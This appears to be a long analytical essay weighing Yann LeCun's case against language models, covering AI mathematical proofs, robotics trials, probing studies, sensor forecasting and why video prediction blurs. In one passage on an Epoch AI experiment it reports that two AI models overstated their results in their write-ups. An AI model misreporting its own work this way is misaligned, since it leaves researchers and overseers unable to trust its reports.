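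These successes all involve symbols, but they also have results that a computer can check. Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, and Sumner could compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since long before ChatGPT, wrote after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". On this view, LeCun is right that LLMs have a limit but slightly wrong about what it is, because they struggle when checking an answer is slow or expensive, whether or not the answer consists of symbols.

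An experiment by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), helps to separate the two explanations. Epoch asked two models to invent a method for training neural networks as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. The work was in code and mathematics, the fields LeCun exempts, but the models could test their ideas only by running expensive experiments. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

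This result is evidence against the view that LLMs are about to take over AI research. It doesn't quite support LeCun's explanation either, since he predicts trouble with the physical world and the models failed at desk work. One experiment with models that are no longer the newest can't settle the matter, but the cause of the failure matters in practice. If LeCun is right, the remedy is a new architecture, whereas if the problem is checking, companies could make a lot of progress with better tests and simulators while keeping the LLM.

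### Forecasts that have come due

LeCun has made enough specific predictions over the years for a rough assessment of his accuracy. His best-known wrong prediction came on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He said that no text explains that an object sitting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would therefore never learn it. By the following year, chatbots were answering questions about this example correctly. Some may have been trained on discussions of it, but they also correctly answered similar questions about trays and trolleys.

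A second miss came with a formula. If an LLM has a probability $e$ of going wrong at each token, and one wrong token ruins the answer, then the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

If a language model makes one error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about one in 22,000. LeCun presented this argument on a slide at Harvard in March 2024, and Goldfeder and colleagues repeated in 2026 that the errors of such models grow exponentially with length. The same calculation gives absurd results for the Riemann proof. Even if each of its 17 million lines had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be about one in 24 million.

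The arithmetic is correct, but it holds only if no mistake is ever fixed. Suppose a model gets half of its steps wrong, but a checker rejects every bad step and the model gets up to 20 independent tries at each one. The chance of failing all 20 is $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million, so a proof of a thousand steps would succeed about 99.9% of the time. This is the kind of search LeCun has been asking for, and it counts in his favour that the companies had to add something like it, though he was wrong to think that a token predictor would make a poor foundation for it. His proposed world models can also accumulate errors, because a model that plans several steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next.

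His forecast about AI in science has been more accurate. He told Manyika that AI would remain a tool "for a long time", and that scientists would direct it as a professor directs a doctoral student, even when it solved individual problems better than they could. That describes the work on the Riemann hypothesis fairly well, including near the end, when the AI overtook the scientists directing it. He has also been right so far that household robots and cars that can drive anywhere would not arrive along with chatbots.

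LeCun was not alone in not expecting such fast progress in mathematics. Mowshowitz notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested "maybe 2050" for the Riemann hypothesis 35 days before the proof. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus were still predicting a date in the 2040s.

Several of LeCun's forecasts are still open. On the *Unsupervised Learning* podcast, he said he expected demonstrations of world models in robotics, industrial control and healthcare within 12 to 18 months, according to a summary on the website Video Highlight. His prediction that the industry will recognise the shift away from LLMs by early 2027 looks doubtful with only a few months to go. Investors are putting money into world models, but this autumn's results gave the large companies strong reason to continue with LLMs.

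### Opponents and allies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, disagrees with him about what next-word prediction requires. In a 2023 interview with CBS, Hinton argued that a system has to understand a sentence to predict the next word really well. For example, to continue "The train leaves at 3.40 and takes 55 minutes, so it arrives at", a network can either memorize that exact sentence or learn to add times. Given enough different sentences, learning to add is simpler than memorizing them all. LeCun replies that this works because language is easy. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October that understanding language "turns out to be easy" and understanding the real world does not. LeCun concedes quite a lot to Hinton here, because he grants that prediction produces some kind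 of understanding.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the present approach to get most of the way to human-level AI. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach the level of Nobel-winning research in several fields within two (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). His forecast for science looks much more plausible now than it did then. His forecast for developers will probably prove wrong if taken literally, since even Sumner's translation project needed an engineer in charge. Sam Altman of OpenAI has gone further, saying that the world is already slipping past human-level AI towards superintelligence.

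Wang gives a more detailed argument than either. He thinks lack of raw intelligence no longer holds AI back in other fields, because the Riemann hypothesis is harder than almost anything people do for a living. In his view, the remaining obstacles are specialist knowledge, context and practical constraints. LeCun would deny that tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, with mathematics above housework. The history of AI supports LeCun, since computers could beat chess champions decades before robots could reliably pick up chess pieces.

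Hassabis stands between the two camps. Kahn reports that he called today's systems "nowhere near" human-level AI and gave even odds of reaching it within the decade, though not with models built exactly like the current ones. He thinks "one or two more breakthroughs" may be needed, and the gaps he lists include learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory and better planning. LeCun would probably agree with most of that list. But Hassabis, who runs Gemini, Google's LLM, hopes to add what is missing, while LeCun thinks a completely different approach is necessary. Since nobody knows what the breakthroughs will look like, the two may disagree less than their companies' strategies suggest.

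LeCun's most eminent ally in considering LLMs a dead end is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in developing reinforcement learning. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that LLMs imitate people, have no real goals and do not learn from the consequences of what they do. He wants machines to learn from their own experience through reinforcement learning. LeCun, in his April slides, advises scientists to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning, and to use reinforcement learning only when a plan fails. Because the two recommend different alternatives, their agreement supports doubts about LLMs more strongly than it supports AMI's approach.

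### What would prove each claim wrong

The claim that LLMs are useless with real-world signals is about the present, so it can be tested without a deadline. One good counterexample would refute it, such as an LLM that read the unprocessed sensor data from a working chemical plant and ran the plant as well as the existing control software.

"Never" is harder to test. A system built around a token predictor, with no separate world model, would refute LeCun's main claim if it learned unfamiliar jobs, including physical ones, about as quickly as a person does. He has set no date by which this should have happened if he is wrong, but he has made shorter-term predictions based on the same view. At VivaTech he said that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", borrowing a phrase of Amodei's. That prediction can be judged at the end of 2027. At Sciences Po he said that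 AI superior to human intelligence would not appear within three years, which means by September 2029. The first prediction is more likely to fail now than when he made it, at least if genius in mathematics counts.

The deadline for his forecast that LLMs will lose their central place falls between 2028 and the end of 2030. The forecast will have failed if the most widely used assistants and programming tools still have an LLM at their core by then. The claim that LLMs will have no part in human-level AI would be false if any such system used one, even just for conversation, but that would not weaken LeCun's case.

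The most likely outcome may be a mixture, such as an LLM that consults a learned world model before it acts. Both sides would then claim to have been right. Engineers could decide between them fairly simply by removing the world model and seeing whether the rest of the system still learns new physical tasks as fast as before.

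## What language models know about the physical world

LeCun's first two claims at RAISE together form the argument that machines lag behind a ten-year-old or a cat because language models learn about the world only through text or tokenised images, so more text and bigger models will not close the gap. The lag is easy to check, but the conclusion depends on its cause, which is harder to establish. Machines might also lag because of the limits of robots' hands, a shortage of data about movement, or how few mistakes people will accept from a car.

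### Moravec's paradox

In his April slides, LeCun says that AI researchers "keep bumping into Moravec's paradox", the observation that what is easy for people is difficult for AI, and the reverse. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving about. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing, grasping and keeping their balance for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract thought is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and people find it hard because they are still bad at it. Nobody can write down rules for holding a wet glass without dropping or breaking it, as they can for long division.

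Moravec's paradox is a useful observation, though people who quote it tend to choose examples that fit it. It supports LeCun's explanation less than he suggests. Moravec was writing about hand-written programs, three decades before the first LLMs. If the same gap appeared then, training on text can't be its only cause.

### How far driverless cars have got

SAE International, a professional body for engineers, sorts automated driving into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car drives itself without anyone ready to take over, but only in the places and conditions its maker has approved, while a Level 5 car has no such limits.

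LeCun is right that there is no Level 5 car, but Level 4 has become a large business. Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The company says its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. They gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, according to state data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Over the summer quarter, the cars had six collisions per million miles, counting even the slightest contact. Waymo's remote staff had to help a car about four times per hundred rides.

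Waymo has suspended its service when road conditions became unusual. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem, and the regulator noted that the November incidents happened after the company had made corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Later in November, Waymo stopped all rides in the Bay Area because of expected flooding, and it is still testing its cars in snow,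 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

A crash in May fits LeCun's argument particularly well. A police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its cameras. When they had gone, the car drove on without a new signal and hit another vehicle. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo found its software did not keep following an order while the person who gave it was out of sight. By contrast, a cat that sees a mouse run behind a sofa will wait for it to come out. Waymo has since fixed this with a software update, but LeCun could say that a system with a proper model of the scene would not have needed that fix.

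None of this is much evidence about language models, because Waymo's cars learn mainly from cameras, radar, laser scanners and records of driving. They had covered 170 million miles without a driver by May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). A teenager who averages 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles in LeCun's 20 hours of practice. The comparison supports his view that machines learn slowly. But Waymo had plenty of real-world data and still did not reach Level 5, so the lack of a Level 5 car is poor evidence that training on text is the problem.

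### Robots in homes and factories

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, ran one of the more careful household trials in September 2026. It tested its robots in 30 homes where it had collected no data, on three jobs: putting 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, folding towels and making a bed. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure set the scoring rules in advance, used toys, towels and bedding that were new to the robot, gave no partial credit, and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure. The robot had up to a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel.

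It completed 237 of its 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. A ten-year-old would succeed nearly every time and could pick up a toy in less than a minute. But these attempts took place in strangers' homes, whereas the company's previous system had depended on data from the places where it would work.

In China, GigaAI has put 100 of its SeeLight S1 robots into household trials. Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, describe one that took just under eight minutes to fetch bread, heat fried chicken in a microwave and serve the meal. Its jobs also included clearing the table and loading the dishwasher, a chore LeCun often mentions. It did this in a model flat, which is much easier than working in a kitchen nobody has prepared.

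Robots do better in factories because the surroundings change less. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure's earlier robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. BMW had to add safety barriers. The article also reports that 1X, which is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, plans to have human experts supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated chores.

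So the premise is still true at the end of 2026, though LeCun overstated it at Davos in January, when he said that "absolutely none" of the companies building humanoid robots had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of that talk, adds that he dismissed the robots' acrobatics as movements computed in advance. That method would not work for making a stranger's bed.

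### From an instruction to a movement

Many of the new robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, a controller that maps images and an instruction directly to movements. Most VLAs start from a language model that can also take in images, so they directly test whether such models are useful in the physical world. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence. Someone might tell it, for example, to clean the kitchen.

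1. Up to four cameras photograph the scene. A vision network turns these pictures, along with several from the previous few seconds, into representations. The controller also receives the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A separate high-level model chooses the next small job, such as "open the fridge door". A person can do this instead by talking to the robot.
3. An image generator draws what the cameras should see once the robot has made some progress, for instance a hand on the fridge handle. It draws new pictures every four seconds, or sooner if the job changes.
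4. The language model, Google's Gemma 3 with about four billion parameters, combines all of this with the written instruction.
5. A smaller network starts with random numbers and corrects them in five rounds until they form a plausible movement, which consists of the next 50 commands to the joints. On most of the company's robots that is one second of motion. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the controller computes a new movement from the latest pictures.

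The random numbers in the last step keep the network from averaging different ways of doing a task. A robot can grip a mug from the left or the right, and the network can settle on either, depending on the random numbers it starts from. A controller that learned the average of the two grips would push the robot's hand into the middle of the mug.

Training resembles next-token prediction. It adjusts the parameters to maximise

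$$\sum \log \pi(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, C_t)$$

where $a_{t:t+H}$ is the movement in the recorded example from time $t$ onwards, $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot had recently observed, $C_t$ is the instruction with its accompanying pictures and labels, and $\pi$ is the probability the network gives to that movement. (The network in step 5 optimises an approximation of this.) An LLM learns which word came next, and a VLA learns what the demonstrator did next.

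Physical Intelligence also trains its network on failed and clumsy attempts. People label each attempt for quality and mistakes, and when the robot is working, its instructions always specify the highest quality and no mistakes. This lets the network learn from bad attempts without copying them.

Ai and colleagues tested the resulting model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. It followed instructions there much better than the company's earlier models. It could respond to "pick up an object I would use to eat soup", which requires knowledge that people mostly put into words. It folded a T-shirt using a type of robot for which it had no laundry training data, about as well as skilled human operators did when they first controlled that robot remotely. It also obeyed when told to put the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the dish bin, although all its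 training examples showed the opposite.

Results vary widely in other trials. *RxBrain* (2026) reports success rates of 97% for setting a table, 95% for folding and storing glasses and 68% for picking up rubbish, over 100 attempts at each, but the robots had trained on data from the same jobs. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a VLA that faced the same four objects with six different instructions. It made the same movement whatever the instruction and never succeeded, so building a robot controller on a language model evidently doesn't guarantee that the robot will use language at all. A new training method raised its success rate to 50%, or 40% when the researchers reworded the instructions.

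### The number of examples

LeCun's main objection to these systems is that they imitate. In his slides he asks why they need "enormous numbers of examples" or massive simulation, and answers that a controller that maps a situation straight to an action cannot predict what the action will do. At Davos he compared VLAs to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs made of handwritten rules that worked well in narrow fields until adding rules became too expensive. He expects demonstrations to become too expensive in the same way.

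*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) shows why LeCun worries. It describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded robot movement, about twice as long as a ten-year-old has been awake. The model set a record on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, with a success rate of 57.4%.

Developers reply that the examples don't have to come from robots, and that a robot with general experience needs fewer of them to learn a new job. For its September trial, Figure first trained its network on videos of people doing everyday things, which volunteers record with phones and wearable cameras. The collection grows by about 50,000 hours a day. Figure's earlier *Project Go-Big* reported that a robot learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone.

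The company also trained two networks of the same design in the same way for the three household jobs, but only one had learned from the films first. That one achieved the 56%, and the other achieved 9%. The network that had learned from the films also needed half as much data about a job as Figure's previous system to reach the same success rate, even though the company tested the previous system in the place where it had trained.

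This is a good answer to the complaint about cost, since filming people is much cheaper than steering robots by hand. Figure calls its result "zero-shot" because the homes and objects were new to the robot, but the robot had already practised making beds elsewhere. The result therefore does not show that a robot can do a job for the first time without training, as the ten-year-old in LeCun's example can.

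Physical Intelligence has come closer to what LeCun means. Its robot put a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance the robot hadn't encountered before, while a person talked it through the steps. The company can then train the high-level model on those spoken instructions so that the robot does the job alone. Parents teach children in much this way, although a child needs fewer words and remembers the lesson without retraining.

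Figure's success also partly supports LeCun's case. Its previous system started from a language model with vision, whereas the new one started from random numbers and learned from video of human behaviour, as LeCun recommends. He also recommends that robots plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, which Figure's robots do not do. V-JEPA 2 does plan this way, but its published robot trials involved simpler jobs, such as moving a cup.

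### What researchers find inside a text-trained network

LeCun's explanation would be strongest if networks trained on text contained nothing but facts about words. Researchers began testing this several years ago with *probes*. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read some fact from a network's representation. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed place names to Meta's Llama 2 models and recorded the representation $h$ of each name. They then looked for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

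$$\text{latitude} \approx w \cdot h + b$$

and did the same for longitude. After fitting the formula on some places, they tried it on others. It put towns around the world roughly where they belong, and similar formulas recovered when historical figures had lived and when films had come out. For places within New York City it worked much less well. The network had never seen a map, but people write about Marseille together with Toulon more often than with Oslo, and the text contains enough of such hints to reconstruct a rough one.

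A probe can show that a network's representations contain information, but not that the network uses it. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested for both in a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Their probes could read the positions of the discs from the network's representations. When they altered a representation as if one disc had changed colour, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This showed that the network had learned to represent the board from the moves alone and used that representation to make its predictions.

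Later experiments on subjects messier than Othello, which has 64 squares and exact rules, were less encouraging. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained roads that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

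In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues ran a test closer to LeCun's favourite example from astronomy. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* they trained a network that accurately predicted the orbits of planets, then adapted it to predict the force acting on each planet. The formula that best described its answers was not Newton's law of gravity, and it changed depending on which solar systems they looked at. The network had learned to continue orbits without learning the simple rule that governs them.

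These results contradict the strong form of LeCun's explanation, since text does teach a network a fair amount about the physical world. His failed prediction about the object on the table is further evidence against it. The results also show that this knowledge can have gaps that ordinary questions don't reveal but a robot would soon encounter. But the taxi and planet networks learned from routes and positions, not human writing, so their failures can't come from text. Those failures suggest that accurate prediction of the next item does not necessarily produce a good model of what underlies the data. LeCun might welcome that conclusion, but a JEPA also learns by predicting, and these experiments don't show that it would have found Newton's law.

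### Are language models useless with sensor data?

An LLM receives the temperatures of a jet engine as a string of digits. Its training text contained few such strings, and little else in that text helps predict the next reading. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), Mingtian Tan and colleagues tested how much LLMs contribute to such forecasts. They took three forecasting systems built around a pretrained LLM and removed the LLM or replaced it with a much simpler component. The forecasts did not get worse, and in most cases they improved, so "completely useless" is a fair description of what the text training added to these systems, at least.

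The result changes when the same kind of network trains on measurements. In *Chronos* (2024), Abdul Fatir Ansari and colleagues at Amazon rescaled series of numbers such as electricity demand, divided the range of values into about 4,000 bins, and treated each bin as a token. A reading of 920 might become bin 2,310 and the next reading bin 2,315. They then trained a standard language-model architecture to predict the next token. On 27 datasets it had not trained on, the trained model forecast about as well as methods fitted to each one, and sometimes better.

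This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim in his slides that token-based generative models "simply do not work" with high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data. He can answer that Chronos's data was not high-dimensional, because it handled one series at a time, while his jet engine has a thousand sensors that affect one another. Amazon also soon moved away from bins. Tokens had worked, but a later version, Chronos-Bolt, which takes in groups of readings without first rounding them to tokens, is much faster and somewhat more accurate.

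Google researchers applied the approach to people with SensorLM (2025), which learned from about 60 million hours of smartwatch data paired with written descriptions. It could recognise activities it had not been trained to label, whereas general-purpose LLMs given the measurements as text did little better than guessing. LeCun's remark therefore probably holds for an engineer who pastes raw sensor readings into a chatbot, but training a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on those readings may produce something quite useful.

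The remark is too strong for language models with vision. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares a new VLA with a plainer one that its makers built from Qwen3-VL, a language model with vision, without any general robot training beforehand. After both had learned the tasks, the plainer model succeeded in 77.5% of trials on short one-armed tasks under familiar conditions, compared with 92.5% for the new one. On longer tasks under unfamiliar conditions, the plainer model succeeded in 47.5% and the new one in 82.5%. Each task had only ten trials, so the percentages are rough, but a system that is useless with video could not have scored 77.5%. The larger gap under unfamiliar conditions suggests that experience of movement matters most when the surroundings change.

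### Text, tokens or architecture

LeCun's complaint could be about the data a language model learns from, the tokens it reads and writes, or the design of the network.

The transformer can't be the problem, since V-JEPA is one too. Tokens from a fixed list are a more plausible cause, but newer systems have already stopped relying on them where they cause trouble. Many models with vision cut a picture into patches and give the network a list of numbers for each. Engineers also call each of these lists a token, although it has little in common with a word piece. π0.7 also outputs movements as continuous numbers. LeCun's description of tokenised images mixed with text fits some models better than others.

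LeCun is largely right about text. Writing leaves out most of what one needs to know to handle objects, because people rarely describe how hard they squeeze a sponge, and a trillion more words would contain little more about it. However, hardly anyone building robots now proposes to train them on text alone. Developers use a language model for what people do write down, such as what one uses to eat soup, and other data for the rest. To rule out this combination, LeCun needs the stronger claim that predicting the data themselves, whether words, pixels or movements, is the wrong way to learn about the world, and the performance of text-only models can't settle whether that is true.

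### Other reasons for the gap

Hardware explains part of the gap. Until recently most robots had little or no sense of touch, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents fingertip sensors and palm cameras as new. Large networks are also too slow to correct a slipping grip, so Figure's *Helix* had a slower language model set the goal while a small, fast network adjusted the movement 200 times a second. But letting a person steer a robot shows whether its body is good enough. Human operators can fold shirts with the machines Physical Intelligence uses, and 1X is counting on remote experts to handle chores its robot can't manage alone. For jobs like these, the body is adequate, though perhaps slow, and the control falls short.

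A shortage of suitable data probably explains more. The internet holds trillions of words but very few records of which forces and joint movements accomplish a task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) identified coping with new settings and objects, rather than agility, as the main difficulty. Similarly, according to the robotics newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5*, robots can perform popular demonstrations such as folding laundry in the right light with everything in the right place, but "the real world is made almost entirely of the wrong circumstances." Figure's comparison is the best evidence for this explanation, because the company changed only the earlier training data. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) likewise reports that a controller trained on video and movement together beat a VLA at everyday jobs such as tidying a drawer.

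Physical tasks also require high reliability, which makes AI look further behind in the physical world than it is. A programmer can discard a chatbot's bad answer and ask again, but a robot can't undo a broken plate, so the error formula that failed for mathematical proofs works better here. A robot that handles each dish correctly 99% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of loading 40 dishes without an accident. Cars have to be even more reliable. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The teenager in LeCun's example has learned to drive but hasn't mastered it. New teenage drivers crash far more often than experienced ones, and a taxi company with their record would lose its licence.

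These explanations weaken the inference from "machines lag behind a child" to "language models are the wrong foundation", but they don't refute it. A child copes very well with poor data and unfamiliar kitchens, and a better way of learning might let a machine do the same. A fair test would train a VLA and a JEPA planner on the same video and test both in the same 30 homes.

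## Why predicting video is harder than predicting words

LeCun argues against predicting the data themselves, whether text or video. He starts, in The Next Web's paraphrase, from the point that a language model can score every option in its dictionary because the number of options is limited, but video has no such list. The mathematics behind the blurry average he described at RAISE holds for one way of training a network, but most of today's video generators are trained in other ways.

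### A list for words but not for frames

The last step in an LLM turns scores into probabilities. The network gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every probability positive, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to 1. After "The ball rolled to the", the scores might be 8 for "left", 8 for "right", 6 for "side" and far below zero for the other 100,000 or so tokens. The probabilities of those three words are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, which represent the network's uncertainty about which way the ball went.

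Doing the same for video would require a score for every possible frame. A frame of 832 by 480 pixels, a common size for video generators, has about 1.2 million brightness values, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. Each value can be any of 256 levels, so the number of possible frames has about 2.9 million digits.

That number is still finite, though, and there are also too many possible pages of text to list. An LLM avoids having to list them by choosing one token at a time. A network can treat a picture the same way, choosing one brightness value at a time from a list of 256, and Aäron van den Oord and colleagues did this with small images in 2016. But one second of video at 24 frames per second would take nearly 29 million choices, about as many as there are tokens in 200 novels, and most of them would determine details such as the exact shade of a wall. Video is therefore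 harder to predict because of the size of each frame, not because the options are infinite.

### Where the blur comes from

The simplest way to do without a list is to have the network output a single frame and penalise it by *squared error*. For each pixel, the training procedure subtracts the predicted brightness from the true one and squares the difference, then adds up the results. Suppose that the same opening scene can continue in several ways, so that the true brightness $y$ of a pixel varies around an average $\mu$. If the network predicts $c$, its expected penalty is

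$$E[(y-c)^2] = E[(y-\mu)^2] + (\mu-c)^2$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the pixel is, and the network can't change it. The second term is zero when $c = \mu$. The best prediction for each pixel is therefore its average over the possible futures, so the best frame looks like all the possible frames overlaid.

In a simple example, a white ball on a black background goes left or right with equal chance. To keep the arithmetic short, we can shrink the picture to two pixels, one for each place the ball may end up, with 1 for white and 0 for black.

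| Predicted frame | Penalty if the ball goes left | Penalty if it goes right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on the left | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| No ball | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half-bright ball in both places | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The half-bright ball has the lowest average penalty, so training pushes the network towards predicting a frame that no camera would record. With ten possible places, the lowest-penalty frame would show a tenth of the ball's brightness in each. A camera panning across an unfamiliar room has far more than ten possible outcomes.

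This penalty is closely related to the LLM's, which is $-\log p$ for whatever came next. If $p$ is a bell curve centred on the prediction $c$, then $-\log p$ is the squared error times one constant plus another. A squared-error network therefore also predicts a distribution, but one with a single hump, and representing the ball's two possible next frames takes two. A distribution with two humps can give each of the real frames a probability of 0.5 and the half-bright one almost nothing.

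LeCun helped work this out more than a decade ago. In *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) trained networks to predict the next frame of short clips of people in action and scored them on the parts of the picture that moved. On a scale where higher means closer to the true frame, the network trained to minimize squared error scored 27.6, lower than the 28.6 scored by repeating the previous frame.

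Penalising the absolute difference instead of its square helped a little, but it replaces the average with the median. If the ball has ten equally likely places, each pixel is black nine times out of ten, so the median frame contains no ball. Adversarial training helped more. In this method, a second network learns to tell real continuations from predicted ones, and the first learns to fool it. A half-bright ball is easy to identify as fake, so the first network has to predict a fully bright ball in one place. Together, adversarial training and a penalty for losing sharp edges raised the score to 31.5, about the same as that of an older method that extends the motion already visible.

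Mathieu and colleagues expected better pixel predictions to come with better representations of the world. LeCun has since abandoned that idea, and his April slides cite their paper as evidence that predicting pixels produces blurry results.

### How newer generators avoid the blur

Most video generators are now *diffusion models*. To train one, developers add random noise to real videos and have a network estimate the clean originals. To generate a video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. Training usually minimizes squared error, so each estimate is still an average, but only over the videos that fit the current noisy picture, and fewer videos fit as the noise decreases.

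The ball shows how this works. Let $d$ be the brightness on the left minus the brightness on the right, so that $d$ is 1 for a ball on the left, −1 for a ball on the right and 0 for the half-bright pair. If $x$ is the value of $d$ after adding noise of typical size $\sigma$, the estimate with the smallest squared error is

$$\hat{d} = \tanh(x/\sigma^2)$$

where $\tanh$ is a curve that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose the process starts at $x = 0.9$ with a noise level of 3, and moves part of the way towards the current estimate each time the noise level drops.

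| Noise level $\sigma$ | Noisy value $x$ | Best estimate of $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The first estimate is almost the half-bright pair, and the last shows a sharp ball on the left. Starting from −0.9 would have put the ball on the right. The random start selects one outcome, which the squared-error network could not do, and over many runs each outcome appears about half the time.

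Other generators choose from a finite list of video patches. A separate network learns perhaps 1,000 typical patches and replaces each patch of a frame with the nearest one on the list. For each position in the frame, the generator then assigns a probability to every entry, as an LLM does with tokens. A frame of 1,000 patches can take $10^{3000}$ different forms, but the generator chooses among only 1,000 options at a time. The replacements are approximate, and developers can reduce the error by using more and smaller patches.

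The blur is therefore a poor argument for abandoning generative models altogether, as LeCun advises other scientists to do in his slides, though it is a good argument against predicting one frame with squared error. He knows about methods such as diffusion, which he describes in the same slides as a way of sampling a hidden variable that selects one of the possible futures. His objection to generative models must rest on something other than blur.

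### What sampling leaves unsolved

LeCun's remaining objection is that generative models "must predict every detail in the data", in the words of his slides, while a JEPA can ignore what is irrelevant or unpredictable. A generator has to make up whatever it can't predict, such as what is round the corner. In a small example from *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) gave the video generator Wan 2.2 a picture of a rubber duck on a table and described the duck as stationary, but the generator added a hand that interfered with it. The hand no longer appeared when the description specified that the scene contained nothing else.

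Predicting detail also takes up the network's capacity. Suppose a moving ball covers 400 pixels of a frame and a tree's fluttering leaves cover 40,000, and the network's error per pixel is the same for both. Reducing the error on the leaves by 1% then lowers the total error as much as predicting the ball perfectly. But the leaves don't matter to a robot trying to catch the ball. Training on pixels weights things by how much of the picture they fill, which often has little to do with their importance for action.

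Planning by sampling videos also takes a lot of computation. To have a 95% chance of seeing an accident that happens once in 100 attempts, a planner would have to generate about 300 videos of the same action. Each video would have to include details like the pattern of the carpet, even though the plan depends only on whether the glass falls off the table.

The complaint about detail is somewhat out of date, because many generators no longer work directly on pixels. They first compress the video into a much smaller set of numbers, discarding detail that viewers would hardly notice, and run the diffusion process on those numbers. But the compression keeps what makes a picture look right, so it might keep the pattern of a tablecloth and lose a hairline crack in a cup. A weaker form of LeCun's objection still applies, because a generator can produce a convincing video while being wrong about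 the things that matter for action.

### Tests of whether video generators obey physics

Researchers can test that weaker claim, though it is hard to do well. The Physics-IQ benchmark, which researchers including several at Google DeepMind published in 2025, compares generated videos with films of 66 real experiments, such as a ball hitting a rubber duck. A generator typically receives a description and the frame three seconds into an eight-second film, and has to produce the remaining five seconds. The score depends on where, when and how strongly things move, and on how closely the pixels match the real film. Because no experiment repeats exactly, the researchers filmed each one twice and used the difference between the two films as the standard for a perfect score. They found almost no relation between how realistic a generator's videos looked and how well the videos followed the physics.

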